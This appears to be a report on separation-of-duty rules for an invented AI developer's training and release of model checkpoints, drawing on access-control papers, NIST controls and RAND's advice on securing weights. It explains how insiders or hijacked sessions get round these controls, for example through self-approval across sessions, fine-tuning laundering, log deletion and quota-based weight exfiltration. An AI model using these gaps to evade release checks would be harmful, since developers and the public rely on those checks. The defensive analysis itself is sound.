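*Separation of Duty in Role-Based Environments* (Simon and Zurko, 1997) argues that static separation is too rigid for real organisations, because people often have legitimate reasons to act in two roles that a static rule would keep apart. In the paper's purchasing example, the same employees usually create and approve orders, but nobody may approve an order they created. A static rule would divide the staff permanently into creators and approvers. An AI developer could have the same problem if its best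 reviewers of a new model are researchers who train other models.

Their evidence for this is fairly thin. They cite a 1990 study by Nash and Poland of a security device that businesses used to authorise transactions. The device kept the manager who chose the authorising officers separate from the officers themselves, but its documentation suggested that small companies could let the same people fill both roles. This is a believable account of how small companies behave, but it doesn't show how often static rules fail.

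Kuhn makes a more limited case for dynamic separation, which he calls "run-time exclusion". He thinks it gives some flexibility to organisations that are too small to divide privileges rigidly, or that find rigid division impractical for some other reason. He suggests that they also check audit records afterwards to see whether people kept their duties separate. At the invented developer, this works only if the person being audited isn't also the Log Keeper.

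A dynamic rule can be met with fewer people than a static one. A static rule with n = 2 over all seven roles needs seven people. A dynamic rule with the same numbers lets Ana, Ben and Chen fill all seven roles between them, but it would also let Ana fill them by herself, as long as she activated them one at a time. Kuhn notes that under run-time exclusion one user could be authorised for every role in the system, provided the roles are never all active together.

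Kuhn also proves that static exclusion of two roles implies dynamic exclusion, since nobody can activate a role without holding it. A dynamic rule is therefore redundant for a pair that already has a static one. Using both kinds of rule helps when the dynamic rule is stricter. For example, the developer could forbid anyone to hold four or more of the seven roles, or to activate two or more of them in one session. Its three employees can satisfy both rules, but only the static rule requires more than one person.

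### One person does both jobs

Li and colleagues object that dynamic rules don't seem to enforce separation of duty at all.

1. The developer wants training a checkpoint and approving its release to take two people. It puts Trainer and Release Approver under a dynamic rule with n = 2. Ana holds both roles.
2. Ana opens a session, activates Trainer and writes a checkpoint.
3. She ends the session.
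4. She opens another session, activates Release Approver and signs the checkpoint.

Ana never had two of the roles active at once, so she has obeyed the rule, and yet she has done both steps alone.

Li and colleagues trace the problem to the definition of a session. Each session has exactly one user, so a task that needs two people always takes at least two sessions. A rule that applies only within a single session therefore can't ensure that the next session belongs to Ben and not to Ana again. They conclude that the motive for dynamic rules is least privilege, not separation of duty, and leave such rules out of the rest of their analysis.

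ANSI's standard lets Ana drop the Trainer role and activate the Release Approver role within the same session, so she doesn't even need to log out between steps.

### Does the objection hold?

The argument applies only if Ana holds both roles. If a static rule prevents that, it already protects the release by keeping her from doing both jobs, and the dynamic rule is redundant.

Ana also has to be able to use the roles one after the other. ANSI's cashier does this, and the reason for having a dynamic rule is to let people switch. Even if a developer banned simultaneous sessions or made people wait a day before changing roles, she could still sign her own checkpoint on Tuesday.

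The system might not connect her second step to her first. ANSI's dynamic rule doesn't, because it checks only the roles that are active now. A rule that used a record of who had written the checkpoint could stop her, and Simon and Zurko use their purchasing example to argue for such rules. They say that simple dynamic separation doesn't prevent someone from creating an order and approving it at a different time. Their complaint about rigidity is therefore an argument against static rules, but only a weak one for session rules.

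Finally, the objection holds only if her work outlasts the change of role. When the cashier drops her role, the drawer closes. If a supervisor can correct only an open drawer, the cashier can't become a supervisor and approve corrections to her own. The session rule does separate the two acts in this case, so "at all" is too strong as a general claim about dynamic rules.

A checkpoint is different because the developer saves it to keep it after the training session ends, so the objection holds for training and release.

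### What supporters of session rules claim

ANSI largely agrees about the benefit. In its standard, ANSI says dynamic rules extend support for least privilege, because users have different permissions at different times and lose them when a task no longer requires them. But the standard also lists these rules under separation of duty, so a manager who reads only the name could easily expect a dynamic rule to stop Ana.

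Ana's two sessions don't contradict Kuhn, who claims safety only "within a single user session". His claim also requires complete exclusion, which means that no other role has the permissions of the exclusive roles.

Ferraiolo, Kuhn and Sandhu (2007) defend sessions on the same ground in *RBAC Standard Rationale*, arguing that without them all of a user's roles would always be active, which could violate least privilege. They were replying to Li, Byun and Bertino, who wanted the standard to make sessions optional. Li, Byun and Bertino hadn't raised the objection that one person can use two sessions in turn, and the reply doesn't address it.

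The two groups did disagree about how many roles a session should allow. Li, Byun and Bertino wanted the standard to accept systems in which a user can activate only one role at a time. They argued that this makes least privilege easier to check, because an auditor can examine each role separately. For the invented developer's seven roles, the auditor would check seven sets of permissions, instead of the 127 possible combinations if users could activate any number of roles together. Ferraiolo and his co-authors replied that administrators would then create large roles to cover entire jobs, or users would have to log on and off many times during a work session. People might also end up with a separate account for each role, which creates other problems for separation of duty. A dynamic rule with n = 2 over all seven roles also limits users to one role at a time, so a developer that wants such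 a rule should expect the same complaints.

### What a session rule does stop

Least privilege still helps, because other people can misuse Ana's permissions. Simon and Zurko describe a Trojan horse, a program with a hidden malicious function, that approves its author's order without the approver's knowledge. At the invented developer, Ben could hide such code in a tool and wait for Ana to run it. If all her roles were active, the code could sign Ben's checkpoint in her name.

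Suppose instead that Ana runs her training jobs with only Trainer active. A badly written script that tries to sign every checkpoint in a folder will fail, because the session doesn't have the approve permission. An attacker who takes over the session can write a doctored checkpoint but can't sign it or change who has access to the weight storage. Ana could have got the same protection by choosing to leave her other roles off. The rule is useful because people forget to do that, or find it convenient to have everything on.

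Even when the protection works, the attacker's doctored checkpoint is still in storage, and Ana may later sign it in good faith.

A session rule gives no protection if an attacker can activate the other role. Under ANSI's standard, the system checks whether Ana holds the role and owns the session, but not whether she made the request herself. Malicious code running with her authority might therefore drop Trainer, activate Release Approver and sign. Someone who has stolen her login details could open a second session. The same danger exists when an AI agent runs the session for her.

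How well a session rule contains a hijacking thus depends on what a user must do to change roles. Simon and Zurko's Adage toolkit normally activated roles automatically as the user needed them, but administrators could require the user to confirm powerful roles over a "trusted path", a direct connection to the security system that other programs couldn't imitate. Administrators could require confirmation the first time someone used the role in a session or at every action. Simon and Zurko suggested requiring it every time for an officer who authorised transactions, and not at all for an ordinary clerk.

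The invented developer could copy this by asking Ana to confirm each signature on a separate device, but not her actions as Trainer. Simon and Zurko warn against requiring confirmation for everything, because people look for ways around security procedures that annoy them. They also note that keeping all roles active makes little difference when an insider deliberately abuses her access, because she may perform the same actions on the same objects either way.

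A dynamic rule can also fail within a single session if roles inherit permissions. Li, Byun and Bertino point out that this depends on how the product handles inheritance. Suppose Senior Trainer inherits from Trainer, and Release Manager inherits from Release Approver. Some systems give the senior role the junior role's permissions without marking the junior role as active. In such a system, Ana could activate both senior roles in one session and have the write and approve permissions together, while the system counted no active roles from {Trainer, Release Approver}.

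ANSI lets vendors decide whether activating a senior role also activates the junior one. Li, Byun and Bertino recommend activating both whenever users can have several roles active at once. If the system in this example does so, it counts two active roles from the set and refuses the activation. A developer can test this in a few minutes with two dummy roles.

### Limits on how many people are active

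Simon and Zurko describe another control on activation, which counts people instead of roles. A cardinality limit on activation either prevents more than N people from being active in a role at the same time or requires at least N. If active_users(r) is the set of people who have role r switched on in some session now, the two versions are

$$|\text{active\_users}(r)| \le N \qquad \text{and} \qquad |\text{active\_users}(r)| \ge N$$

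Limiting how many people can use a role at once is different from limiting how many people hold it. For example, the developer could appoint ten Release Approvers but let only two of them work at any one time. This reduces the number of powerful sessions an attacker could hijack, but it separates duties no better than limiting the number of holders does.

Nash and Poland's security device used a daily version of this idea. Each day, one or two officers from each of two groups served as officers of the day, and one from each group had to authorise every transaction. The limit on numbers restricted who could authorise transactions that day, but the requirement for an officer from each group ensured that a second person was involved.

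A minimum of two is closer to what separation of duty requires. Suppose the developer requires at least two active Key Custodians before anyone can use a decryption key. Taken literally, the rule would prevent anyone from starting, since the first custodian to activate the role would be alone. The system therefore has to let one custodian, Ana, activate the role but withhold its permission until a second, Ben, has activated it too. Simon and Zurko don't discuss this difficulty, and the mechanisms they list for Adage include a maximum team size but no minimum number of active members. ANSI's standard has no such minimum either. When Ana activates a role, the standard's commands check her roles and session, but not how many other people are active.

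Even a working minimum guarantees only that a second person has the role active. Ben may have activated Key Custodian to unlock a different key, or left his session open while he went to lunch, and either way Ana can unlock whatever she likes. Two-person approval is stronger because Ben has to authorise the particular operation, and the developer should want that for a step as dangerous as decrypting a full set of weights.

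The system must also count people, not accounts. Simon and Zurko's limits apply to "principals", or authenticated identities, and one person can have several. Adage could group all of a user's principals, but its designers admitted that it could not be certain it had found them all, so administrators had to make sure by other means. A user-based dynamic rule has the same weakness. If nobody checks whether two accounts belong to the same person, Ana can log in under both and meet the minimum of two by herself.

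## How can a rule follow one checkpoint from training to release?

To stop Ana from signing her own checkpoint in a later session, the system has to record who did what to each checkpoint and check that record before every step. Researchers designed rules like this before ANSI had a standard and called them dynamic separation of duty, the name ANSI later gave to its session rules. In the older sense, a person may perform any step of a task but not two steps on the same object.

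Ferraiolo and Kuhn used the older sense in 1992. Their example is a payment that one employee initiates and another authorises. An employee may hold both roles but may not authorise a payment that he or she initiated. They thought a static ban on holding both could cost a business more than the losses it prevented. But a system that enforces the flexible version has to check the user's ID as well as their roles, since two people with identical roles may get different answers about the same payment.

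### A form that carries its own history

Sandhu (1988), in *Transaction control expressions for separation of duties*, proposed attaching to each object a list of the steps it must go through and the role that may perform each one. As people carry out the steps, the system replaces the roles with their names, so the list gradually turns into a history. Sandhu (1990), in *Separation of Duties in Computerized Information Systems*, works through the example of a cheque. A clerk prepares it, a supervisor approves it and a clerk issues it. Once Tom has prepared the cheque and Dick has approved it, the expression reads:

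    prepare • Tom;
    approve • Dick;
    issue • clerk;

Tom is a clerk, but the system won't let him issue this cheque because he prepared it, and each step needs a different person. Harry, another clerk, can issue it. Tom can still issue cheques that other people prepared.

Sandhu took the idea from paper forms, which carry their signatures with them, whereas a database record is usually stored apart from the audit trail that shows who changed it. Clark and Wilson had thought this kind of separation of duty so difficult that any official criteria should make it optional. Sandhu disagreed because a voucher goes through a dozen steps at most, and the system can easily store a dozen names. A bank account is harder because it may receive hundreds of debits and credits. He proposed letting people change an account only as a side effect of completing a step on a voucher, so that the voucher's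 short history protects the account too.

A checkpoint's path to release is short, like a voucher's, but people may go on testing, copying and retraining it for years. The invented developer could give each checkpoint a release form with its own expression, and let people change the public service only by completing a form.

Nash and Poland, in *Some Conundrums Concerning Separation of Duty*, stated the rule more generally in 1990 and called it *object-based* separation. A user may perform a transaction on a data item if two conditions hold:

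1. The user has authority to perform that type of transaction on that item.
2. The user has performed no other transaction on it.

Nash and Poland noticed that real offices don't restrict people to fixed steps. When invoices pile up, a purchasing officer with nothing else to do will help the clerks enter them, but he never verifies an invoice he entered. To enforce this, they gave each item a label with one space per type of transaction. Each space records that the transaction isn't permitted, that nobody has performed it yet, or who performed it. Before allowing a step, the system checks that the user's ID doesn't already appear against another type. Nash and Poland report that this was simple to build and very effective in practice, but they give no measurements.

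To see how the rule works for two checkpoints, suppose Ana and Chen each hold the Trainer and Release Approver roles, while Ben holds the Evaluator and Release Approver roles.

| Checkpoint | Request | History before the request | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Ana writes A | Empty | Allowed |
| A | Ben evaluates A | Ana wrote A | Allowed |
| A | Ana approves A | Ana wrote A, Ben evaluated A | Refused |
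| A | Chen approves A | Ana wrote A, Ben evaluated A | Allowed |
| B | Ana approves B | Chen wrote B, Ben evaluated B | Allowed |

The result is the same whether Ana asks in the same session or a month later. She keeps both roles and can use them on different checkpoints, which neither a static rule nor a session rule could safely allow.

### Which history should block a step?

Simon and Zurko distinguish object-based separation from two alternatives.

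*Operational separation* amounts to Kuhn's safety condition, that one person's roles may not together allow them to complete a whole task. It limits which roles a person may hold, so the system can enforce it without a record of past actions.

In Simon and Zurko's narrow sense, *history-based separation* lets one person hold roles that together cover the whole task, but that person may not perform all of the task's actions on the same target or collection of targets.

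The term therefore has two meanings, since writers also use "history-based" for any rule that consults past actions. The narrow version is weaker than its name suggests. Simon and Zurko picture the history as a three-dimensional table of people, actions and targets. Let H(u, a, o) be 1 if user u has performed action a on object o, and 0 otherwise. Let T be the actions in the task, here write, evaluate and approve. If u asks to perform action b on o, the object-based rule allows it only if

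$$\forall a \in T:\quad H(u,a,o) = 0$$

and the narrow history-based rule allows it if

$$\exists a \in T \setminus \{b\}:\quad H(u,a,o) = 0$$

Ana has written A but not evaluated it, so the second condition holds and she may approve her own checkpoint. The task still takes two people, because Ben did the evaluation, but the developer wanted to separate training from approval, and this rule doesn't.

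The developer can forbid that combination directly. Adage, Simon and Zurko's toolkit, had a constraint called NeverDid, which allowed an action only if a specified earlier event had never happened. The developer would allow u to approve o only if H(u, write, o) = 0. The last column below shows this rule.

| Request | Object-based | Operational | Narrow history-based | Trainer may not approve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
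| Ana approves A, which she trained | Refused | Allowed | Allowed | Refused |
| Ana approves B, which Chen trained | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Ben approves A, which he evaluated | Refused | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Ana becomes an Evaluator as well | Allowed | Refused | Allowed | Allowed |

The object-based rule is the safest of these for an individual checkpoint, but it can be stricter than the developer needs. Taken literally, it would stop Ben from running a second test on A, so the developer would probably exempt repeats of the same step.

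Researchers disagree about whether such rules should also control the order of steps. Adage's second constraint, HasDone, could block a checkpoint's approval until someone had evaluated it. Crampton (2003), in *Specifying and Enforcing Constraints in Role-Based Access Control*, considers this unnecessary, because a finance program is unlikely to let anyone issue a cheque that doesn't exist. He leaves order to the application and writes a historical rule as a set of actions that one user must never complete. That seems reasonable for cheques, but a checkpoint can run without having been evaluated, so the developer has to make sure that either the rule or the release software checks for the evaluation.

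### The employee who changes jobs

A developer with a static rule still needs to keep some history, as an example from Li and colleagues shows. Bob has permission to order goods, and he places an order. His employer then takes away that permission and gives him permission to make payments. Bob can now pay for his own order, although he never held both permissions at once.

The same thing could happen with checkpoint A. Ana, who is only a Trainer this time, writes it on Friday. On Monday an administrator changes her role to Release Approver, and on Tuesday she signs A. The system checked the static rule on Monday and correctly found that she held only one of the two roles.

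Li and colleagues suggest two remedies. The employer can clear all active tasks that involve a permission out of the system before taking that permission away from someone, or it can treat those tasks specially, for instance by keeping a history for them.

The first remedy suits purchasing, where most orders close fairly soon. At an AI developer, it would mean withdrawing every checkpoint of Ana's that might still be released. A checkpoint can sit in storage for a year before anyone decides to build a product on it, so it is hard to say when her old tasks have ended. The second remedy would cover nearly everything she had ever trained, so the developer may as well keep a history for all checkpoints.

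### Rules that outlast a session

Chadwick, Xu and colleagues, in *Multi-session Separation of Duties (MSoD) for RBAC*, start from a similar case. A bank doesn't let its tellers audit the bank, but the annual audit may come long after a teller handles cash, and the bank may promote that teller to auditor in between. They attach an exclusion rule to a *business context*, the piece of work to which the separation applies, however many sessions it takes.

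They define one rule for roles and one for privileges, which are what ANSI calls permissions:

$$\text{MMER}(\{r_1,\dots,r_n\},\, m,\, BC) \qquad \text{MMEP}(\{p_1,\dots,p_n\},\, m,\, BC)$$

The first forbids anyone from activating m or more of the listed roles within the business context BC, and the second forbids anyone from using m or more of the listed privileges within it. In a context's name, an exclamation mark means "each one separately" and an asterisk means "all of them together". The bank's rule is MMER({Teller, Auditor}, 2, "Branch=\*, Period=!"). A teller at one branch can't audit any other branch in the same period, but can become an auditor in the next.

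For checkpoints, the developer could write MMEP({write, approve}, 2, "Checkpoint=!"). When Ana asks to approve A, the system looks up what she has done to A, finds that she wrote it, and refuses because approval would be the second listed privilege she used on A. When she asks to approve B, the system finds that she has done nothing to it and allows the request.

A rule can also list the same privilege twice. Chadwick and colleagues give the example of a tax refund that two different managers must approve. Listing the approval twice with m = 2 prevents any manager from approving the same refund more than once. The developer could do the same if it wanted two signatures on each release, but it would need a separate check that the second signature was there.

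The system has to enforce these rules at each request, because it can't do so when an administrator assigns a role or a user activates one. It therefore stores the user's ID, active roles, operation, target, context and time whenever it allows a relevant request. Chadwick and colleagues built this into PERMIS, an existing authorisation system, which is good evidence that it can work. They didn't expect that version to scale, because it had to rebuild its working history from the audit trail every time it started. They planned to use a database instead.

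To save space, the system deletes a context's working history after its last step, although the audit trail keeps a copy. That makes sense for a refund, which is over once the office issues the cheque, but it would cause trouble at an AI developer. If the developer treated release as the last step for A, the system would delete its working record that Ana wrote A just when other people were likely to start building on A. Chadwick and colleagues say that keeping old records harms only performance, so the developer should keep them.

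### May Ana approve a descendant of her own checkpoint?

Suppose Chen *fine-tunes* A (trains it further on a smaller set of examples) and saves the result as C, which Ben then evaluates. May Ana approve C, given that she has never worked on it but most of what it learned came from her training run?

If the system treats C as a new object, C's history contains only Chen and Ben, and Ana may sign. This approach is simple and keeps experienced people available. But Ana could easily get around the rule by asking Chen to run a few minutes of harmless fine-tuning on A and then approving the result. If she had hidden something in A, it might well survive the fine-tuning, and Chen wouldn't have to know that he had helped her.

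The alternative is to carry the history along the checkpoint's *lineage*, the line of earlier checkpoints from which it descends. If W(o) is the set of people who wrote checkpoint o, the set that matters for approval is

$$W^{*}(o) = W(o) \,\cup \bigcup_{p \,\in\, \text{parents}(o)} W^{*}(p)$$

For C this gives Chen and Ana, so neither may approve it. Sandhu saw the need for something like this in 1990. In his example, Dick creates an account and should therefore not approve cheques drawn on it. A cheque is a separate object from the account but related to it, so when Dick tries to approve one, the system can check the account's history, which records him as its creator.

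The cost is that every generation can disqualify more people. If the developer had ten Release Approvers and two new ones worked on each generation, none would be left after five. At the three-person company the problem arises immediately. Chen trained C and Ben evaluated it, so if each step needs a different person, only Ana is left to approve it, and the lineage rule excludes her. The developer could let Ben do both remaining steps, find a fourth person or leave C unreleased. (How often such rules leave work that nobody may finish is a question about the cost of separation in general.)

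A developer could limit this burden by ending the inheritance at any checkpoint that has passed an independent review. If Chen had approved A before he fine-tuned it, C would inherit nothing from Ana. But the review of A might have missed the flaw the developer fears, and the same kind of review could then easily miss it in C.

Nash and Poland's labels suggest another compromise. When a change to an item invalidates earlier steps, the system can mark them as not yet performed. C could keep A's list of trainers but start with no evaluation and no approval. Ben would have to test C from scratch, and his work on A wouldn't disqualify him. The label has space for only one name per type of transaction, so the developer would need to make it hold several. If Chen's name replaced Ana's, the system would let Ana approve C.

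Writing a lineage rule is fairly easy once the system has the family tree. Crampton and Sellwood (2018), in *Relationships, Paths and Principal Matching*, describe a model in which access depends on the path of relationships between a person and an object. Their notation isn't specific to AI, but it fits this case. Let "wrote" link a person to a checkpoint and "parent" link a checkpoint to one derived from it. A plus sign means one or more links of that kind in a row. The developer would define an author of a checkpoint with two rules and then deny authors the right to approve:

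| Rule | Meaning |
|---|---|
| (wrote, none, author) | Whoever wrote the checkpoint is an author |
| (wrote ; parent⁺, none, author) | Whoever wrote any ancestor is an author |
| (author, checkpoint, approve, 0) | Authors may not approve |

The developer would also have to make a denial override any permission that Ana gets from another rule. Deleting the second line restores the policy that treats C as a new object.

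Chadwick and colleagues' contexts allow a cruder rule that doesn't require a record of each checkpoint's ancestry. With "Family=!, Checkpoint=\*", anyone who trained one checkpoint in a model family could not approve any of the others. This rule would cover C, but it would also stop Ana from approving B if the developer had put A and B in the same family, even though B contains none of her work.

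### Where the history comes from

All these rules depend on the system being able to identify the exact file. A filename isn't enough, because someone could obtain approval for A and then save a different file under the same name. Software release systems commonly identify a file by its *content hash*, a short string calculated from the file's contents. If even one number in the weights changes, the hash changes too, and with a modern hash function there is no known practical way to produce a different file with the same hash. If Chen's approval includes A's hash, it applies only to A. When a checkpoint consists of several files, the developer can hash each one, list the results and hash the list.

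The approval should also cover the safeguards. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, for example, are two products that share their weights, so an approval that left out the safeguards wouldn't show which one it was for.

The hashes of A and C look unrelated however briefly Chen trained, so they can't show that C came from A. The developer therefore needs a *provenance record*, a statement of how someone made a file. C's record would contain the hash of C, the hash of its parent A, the hashes of the training data and code, and the identity of the person who started the job. The service that runs the job can then digitally sign the record so that anyone with the matching public key can check that it came from that service and hasn't changed since.

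The signature doesn't prove that the record is true. If Ana could write and sign provenance records herself, she could leave out a parent checkpoint. The training service should therefore generate the record from what it loaded, and keep the signing key where the people running jobs can't use it. Even then, if Ana writes a script and Chen runs it, the record names only Chen unless the developer also records who wrote the code.

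Checkpoint C may pick up some of A's behaviour by training on text that A produced, even if C didn't start from A's weights. A provenance record can list that text as an input, but the developer has to decide whether the people who trained A count as authors of C. If they do, the list of people barred from approving C could grow very long.

*Required reviewers* can supply the names for the later steps. Many code-hosting services let a project block a change until someone other than its author approves it, and can cancel the approval if the author then changes the code. This cancellation works like the reset in Nash and Poland's labels. A release system for checkpoints could require an evaluator and an approver to sign the same hash, then compare both names with the provenance record before allowing deployment.

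Programs may perform some of these steps without a person. Sandhu considered a system in which software decides whether to approve a payment. Others had argued that one program could then handle the whole sequence, provided its programmer didn't use it in production. Sandhu preferred separate programs for preparing, approving and issuing the payment, with no single programmer able to modify all three. If a script at the invented developer passes or fails checkpoints automatically, the history for A should therefore show who last changed the script. Otherwise Ana could weaken the test, train A and have the script evaluate it, with the evaluation recorded under the script's name.

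### One identity and a history nobody can rewrite

A history-based rule compares names, so it fails if Ana has two of them. Chadwick and colleagues acknowledge that their system can't detect a user who acts as a clerk under an identity from one organisation and as an auditor under an identity from another. Some login services make this worse by giving a user a new identifier for every session. The solution is to link all of a person's accounts to one local identity and apply the rules to that. At an AI developer, this would have to include contractors' accounts and any shared account used to launch training jobs, since the rule can't exclude Ana if the history records only that "training-team" wrote A.

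The other requirement is that people can't edit the history that restricts them. Chadwick and colleagues propose a special role that can remove old records from the working history. If Ana held it, she could delete the entry showing that she wrote A and then approve the checkpoint without breaking any remaining rule. This is a reason for the invented developer to keep the Log Keeper role away from anyone who trains or approves models.

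Two early designs deliberately allow limited editing of the record of who performed a step. Nash and Poland worried that during a lunch break, the only person present with authority for the next step might already have performed an earlier one. They thought people would borrow each other's passwords if the rules made them wait. They would let a second person rerun the earlier step and take responsibility for it, much like crossing out a signature on a paper form and signing instead. Sandhu would also let a colleague take over the attribution without redoing the work, while an audit trail kept the original name.

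This is reasonable for a voucher, because the colleague can read it and check every entry. It could work for an evaluation too, if Chen reran Ben's tests. It would be dangerous for training, because Chen can't tell what Ana did by looking at billions of numbers, and if he put his name in place of hers, the system would let her approve A. The developer could let him add his name to the list of trainers, but it shouldn't let anyone remove Ana's.

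## What do laws, standards and developers' own policies require?

The developer in this report's example has so far written its own rules. Real developers can also draw on government standards, published advice on protecting model weights, and the code of practice that accompanies the EU's AI Act. Under the general documents, an organisation should divide its duties or protect itself from insiders, but it can choose which duties to divide and what kind of rule to use. The most specific published rules cover copying weights and changing the code that protects them.

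### A standard with a blank in it

NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* is a catalogue of security measures, or "controls", that organisations select and adapt. Its control on separation of duties, AC-5, requires an organisation only to identify and document the duties that need separating, and to define access authorisations that support the separation. The control leaves a blank for the organisation to fill in with its own list of duties.

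The discussion printed under the control suggests dividing business functions and support functions among different people or roles. The only specific pair it names is access control and audit, which different security staff should administer. At the invented developer, this would stop the Storage Administrator, who changes access rules, from also being the Log Keeper.

AC-5 does not distinguish between static and dynamic rules. A developer that fills in the blank with "training and release approval" could choose a static, session or history-based rule and plausibly claim that it supports separation, even though Ana can get around the session rule. An auditor therefore has to read the rule itself, because confirming that the developer has one proves very little.

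NIST is firmer about scope. Because violations can span several systems, it wants organisations to consider all their systems together when they write their policy. For example, Ana might have no approval rights in the release software but hold an administrator account on the server that runs it. NIST also relies on its identity controls to enforce AC-5, for the same reason that a history-based rule needs one name per person.

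STIG Viewer's *NIST 800-53 Rev 5*, an online index of the catalogue, lists AC-5 only in the moderate and high baselines, which are starting sets of controls for systems where a breach would do more than limited harm. A store of frontier model weights would presumably qualify.

The Missouri Office of Administration's *Separation of Duties* is an example of how an organisation might fill in the blank. It lists development, testing, administration, physical security, IT security and provisioning as functions for different individuals. If an AI developer copied this list and counted training as development, it would separate the Trainer from the Evaluator, but it would still have to add release approval.

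Open Security Architecture's *AC-05 Separation Of Duties* maps the control to controls 5.3 and 5.18 in ISO/IEC 27002:2022, the international guidance that accompanies the ISO/IEC 27001 security standard. The mapping is useful to a company that has to follow both sets of controls, but it means only that they cover similar subjects, so a developer can't assume that satisfying one satisfies the other.

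### Two signatures, one session

In NIST's catalogue, two-person approval is called "dual authorization" and is an optional addition to the control on access enforcement. The organisation again decides which commands need it. The invented developer would probably require it for copying unencrypted weights and for using a decryption key.

NIST suggests rotating approvers so that the same two people don't keep approving each other's requests. It also tells organisations to consider the danger of waiting for a second person when public safety requires an immediate response. Withdrawing a harmful model may be such a case, so a developer could reasonably let one person switch a model off but require two to switch it back on.

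Another optional addition allows an audited override of access controls in emergencies, such as a threat to human life. The organisation defines the conditions for an override and the roles that may use it. Those roles can do what the separation rules forbid, so a developer that checks its roles for dangerous combinations has to include them. If Ana holds an override role, the only remaining protection is someone else reading the audit record afterwards.

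The catalogue also has a requirement close to a session rule. People whose accounts or roles give them access to security functions must use an ordinary account or role for their other work. NIST says this limits exposure while someone is working with privileged access. It lists the rule under least privilege, which is where Li and colleagues thought session rules belonged.

Several other controls address gaps that came up earlier, though none closes them completely:

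- *Concurrent sessions.* An organisation can limit how many sessions an account may have open. A limit of one would close Ana's second window. NIST points out that the limit doesn't cover a user with several accounts, and it does nothing about sessions one after another.
- *Revocation.* When an administrator removes a user from a group, the user may keep access to a file until the next attempt to open it. If Ana moves from Trainer to Release Approver, a training job she has already started might go on writing checkpoints. The developer should end her sessions when it changes her role.
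- *Privilege reviews.* The organisation reviews people's privileges at intervals and removes those they no longer need. This would catch a role that Ana had stopped using. It could easily miss her combination of Trainer and Research Lead, because she needs each role for her job and the reviewer may never ask what they allow together.
- *Shared accounts.* The organisation sets conditions for using them. NIST warns that they reduce accountability, which was the trouble with the "training-team" account.

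### NIST's work on AI

NIST has been adapting the catalogue to AI through "overlays", which select and adjust controls for a particular kind of system. In January 2026 the publications page of NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems* (2025) listed a finished taxonomy of attacks on machine learning but no finished overlay. That month NIST (2026) issued an annotated outline of an overlay for organisations that use and fine-tune predictive AI, which forecasts or classifies. Those organisations have rather different problems from a company training a frontier language model.

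NIST also proposed, "resources pending", to map the catalogue onto its draft guidance for developers on the misuse of powerful models. That overlay would be more relevant here. Any overlay would still be advisory once finished, because NIST tells organisations to use as many or as few of the suggestions as apply to them.

### RAND's rules for copying weights

*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the US research organisation RAND, gives far more specific advice. RAND interviewed 32 experts, including eight senior security staff from frontier AI companies, and defined five cumulative security levels, each designed to stop a more capable class of attacker. Level 1 should stop amateurs, and level 5 should stop the highest-priority operations of the most capable states.

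RAND's recommendations don't address insiders until level 3, although RAND warns that insiders are one of the biggest risks to a system at level 2. A developer could therefore meet every level 2 recommendation and still have one employee who can steal the weights.

At level 3, two operations need more than one person:

- *Copying the full weights.* Several people must approve each copying operation, including a senior executive such as the chief information security officer. They approve a fixed number of copies in advance, and the company monitors and records the copying.
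- *Changing sensitive code.* At least two people must approve each update. Nobody may be able to bypass them by forcing a change through or by editing the files directly.

Both are forms of two-person approval, but the copying rule is stronger in one respect because it specifies one approver's rank. It isn't enough for Ana and Ben to approve each other's copies if a senior executive outside their team must also consent.

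RAND's code rule requires two approvers for a change but doesn't specify whether its author may be one of them. The change takes two people if the author counts as an approver and three if not. A developer that adopts the rule should write down which it means, since the software that enforces the rule will have to implement one or the other.

RAND also calls for security staff to review sensitive actions before they take effect. This divides the work by function, so two colleagues on a training team can't meet the requirement by themselves.

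### How many people may have access?

At the same level, RAND limits the number of people with each kind of access to the weights.

| Access | Most people who may have it |
|---|---|
| Run any code on the weights, with limited output | 100 |
| Work directly with the weights on an isolated network | 50 |
| Copy the weights | 20 |

Like the limits in Gavrila and Barkley's tool, these limits don't separate duties. A thief among the twenty would need a partner only because of the approval rule.

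The experts disagreed strongly about how many people should have access to the weights. Some insisted that weights can't be secure unless the company cuts access to a few dozen people or fewer, while others considered this unnecessary, unfeasible or unjustified. RAND thinks better software can ease the conflict by letting researchers use the weights without being able to read them directly.

One of its proposals lets researchers run any code but limits how much data they can take out. Up to 50 accounts might each get a monthly quota of 1 gigabyte. RAND notes that some frontier models already exceed 1 terabyte, and that a thief could store the weights at lower precision and still have a decent model. If a 1-terabyte model uses 16 bits per weight, a 4-bit copy takes up 250 gigabytes.

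At 1 gigabyte a month, Ana would need about 21 years to remove that copy. Fifty people using their full quotas could do it in five months. A personal quota is therefore a good defence against one thief and a poor one against a large group. RAND also suggests a cap on total output, such as 1% of the size of the weights per year. For the same model that is 10 gigabytes a year, and even fifty conspirators would need 25 years. (These are illustrative limits, and RAND recommends a wide safety margin because part of a model may be dangerous on its own.)

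The experts also disagreed about these limits. Some thought they would be extremely useful and compatible with ordinary work, while others thought they would be ineffective and severely hamper it.

### Delays and guards

Level 4 adds a delay of at least 24 hours before a proposed change to the code that controls access to the weights takes effect. During that time, several people can see the change and block it. RAND intends the delay to counter an attacker who takes over several employees' devices and uses them overnight to propose and approve a malicious change.

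If one attacker controls both Ana's and Ben's accounts, the delay gives the real Ben a day to notice an approval he didn't give. But unlike an approval rule, a delay lets a change through unless someone objects, so the malicious change will still go through after a day if nobody is watching the queue.

The physical rule at level 4 is stricter than anything at level 3. It requires that no individual or pair of individuals can reach the protected machines without further approval or validation. This looks like a separation requirement with k = 3, as defined earlier, though the "validation" might come from a digital system instead of a third person. At the company whose only staff are Ana, Ben and Chen, access could require all three.

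Level 4 also protects the monitoring logs in hardware so that nobody, including the Log Keeper, can edit them. Level 5 requires supervised access for everyone. In 2024 RAND judged level 5 impossible to achieve with the technology then available.

All of this advice concerns theft. RAND deliberately leaves model integrity out of scope, although it mentions that some of its measures could help with integrity too. A developer could follow every recommendation and still let Ana train a checkpoint, test it and approve its release.

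It also says that its levels are neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime. The experts largely agreed about levels 1 and 2 but disagreed about the details of level 3, where the two-person rules begin. They disagreed more deeply about levels 4 and 5. Some thought level 3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states.

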